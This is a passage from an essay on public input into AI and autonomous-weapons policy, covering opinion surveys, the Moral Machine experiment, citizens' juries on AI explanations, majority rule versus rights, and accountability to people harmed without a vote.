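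Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), gave a large sample of Americans different information about accidents, responsibility and human dignity to test which concerns matter most. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed that autonomous weapons made more mistakes than systems operated by humans. They found only limited evidence that concern about dignity increased opposition. This is in some tension with the Ipsos survey, in which most opponents chose crossing a moral line as a reason. People may sincerely endorse a principle when it appears on a list and still give more weight to the number of deaths when they compare two weapons.

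The surveys still have some value. People can consistently dislike a weapon in general and accept its use to save a platoon, just as they can oppose violence but allow self-defence. But a government should be wary of any single percentage, including one that supports its own policy. It could survey people about the particular weapon it plans to buy, and vary who is at risk in the scenarios.

### The Moral Machine

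In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), the largest study of what people want machines to do, Awad and colleagues asked visitors to a website whom a driverless car should kill when its brakes failed. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries, so a single global rule would please some populations more than others.

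The participants had chosen to visit the site, and many were young, educated men. The format also forced them to choose between people. In a later study, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating everyone equally, and most people chose it. The original results could therefore suggest that the public wants cars to rank human lives, even though many people would prefer that cars didn't.

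Even a perfect sample would show only what people prefer, not what is right. Participants in the original study also tended to spare executives over homeless people. If preferences settled what is right, engineers would have a reason to build that ranking into a car. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled out any distinction by age, sex or other personal features in an unavoidable accident. Awad and colleagues did not claim that policymakers should obey the majority. They argued that policymakers need to know when the public will find a rule hard to accept, and the data are useful for that.

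### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly or jury brings together people usually chosen by lot to resemble the population. They hear from experts with different views, discuss the question for several days and make recommendations. Unlike people answering a poll, they have time to notice when two things they want conflict.

In 2019, two juries of 18 people, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, considered whether an AI system should have to explain its decisions if this made it less accurate. For diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, most jurors put accuracy first. For recruitment and criminal justice, they gave more weight to explanations, because a person who knows the reason for a decision can challenge it or do better next time. The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, helped commission the juries. It used the findings in its 2020 guidance with the Alan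 Turing Institute on explaining AI decisions, which tells organisations to fit the explanation to the context.

Other assemblies have had less visible effects. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, brought together 50 people in 2020 to discuss biometric technologies such as face recognition. They made 30 recommendations, including stronger laws and an independent oversight body, but Parliament did not pass a dedicated law in response. In Belgium, 60 randomly selected people met over three weekends in early 2024 to write a vision for AI in Europe. The EU's governments and parliament had already agreed on the AI Act's main terms in December 2023, so the panel came too late to influence them.

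The juries probably had more influence because a regulator asked them a narrow question before writing its guidance. An agency choosing a threshold for fraud flags could do the same, and promise to explain why if it rejected the jury's answer. Critics can fairly object that 36 people have no mandate to bind millions, and that whoever selects the experts can steer the result. These are reasons to leave the final decision to an elected body and to publish what the jurors heard.

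### Majorities and rights

Suppose that 80% of voters, well informed and with time to think, support a fraud program that wrongly stops benefits for a few thousand families. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" over this kind of majority preference. A right to a fair hearing does little for those families if the majority can vote it away whenever it becomes expensive. The majority also has a conflict of interest if the program saves it money.

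The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron opposes giving judges the last word. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) argues that reasonable people disagree about what rights require, and that someone has to settle the disagreement. Judges, like legislators, settle it by majority vote, but far fewer people get a vote. When a court strikes down a law, it replaces the view of elected representatives with that of a few judges, who may be no wiser about how much privacy a welfare claimant should have.

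Waldron's argument assumes a working legislature and a society that takes minority rights seriously, and the second condition often does not hold for machine decisions. The harms of a fraud program fall mainly on claimants, whom other voters may distrust. SyRI, the Dutch system that the court in The Hague stopped, operated only in "problem districts", so most Dutch voters had no reason to fear it. Courts seem best suited to protecting people in that position and enforcing constraints such as the ban on torture. A legislature is better suited to choosing between a threshold of 80% and one of 85%, as long as it chooses openly and does not leave the decision to a software supplier.

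### People who bear the risk without a vote

Voting protects only those who can vote. The risk model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal used nationality as an indicator, and residents without Dutch nationality could not vote in the national elections that might have removed the ministers responsible. Civilians abroad have even less influence. In Sudan, drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in 2026, according to the UN figures in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Sudan has signed but not ratified the UN weapons convention, and Iran, where the school in Minab stood, is not a party either. Even if both countries joined, their governments would not necessarily represent the civilians at risk from drones.

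One democratic principle holds that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin showed in 2007 that this principle, taken literally, would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. It would also let an aggressor's population vote on how its victim may fight back. People at risk can be owed protection and a hearing without being owed a vote.

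Courts can make a state partly accountable to people who cannot vote there. In September 2009, a German colonel ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan, which killed many civilians. Abdul Hanan, whose two young sons were among the dead, took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2021, the court found that Germany had owed him an effective investigation and had carried one out. Hanan had no vote in Germany, but the state had to answer his complaint before judges it did not control. However, the hearing came more than a decade after the strike and could not affect the rules under which the colonel had acted.

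Survivors can speak earlier, while states are writing the rules. Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian bomb-disposal expert who lost both arms and both legs to a cluster munition, campaigned throughout the negotiations to ban the weapons, and the resulting treaty requires its members to help victims. The experts who meet in 2027 could invite testimony from people in Ukraine, Sudan and Minab, but under the consensus rule a single state may be able to keep them out, as Russia kept out observers in November.

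A government can also test its limits by imagining that the risk falls on its own people. If a commander would accept a 5% chance of a wrongful attack on a road in Afghanistan but not on a similar road at home where the military need was the same, the difference cannot come from the weapon or the law of war. The government should then have to explain publicly why it accepts that risk for people who cannot vote it out.
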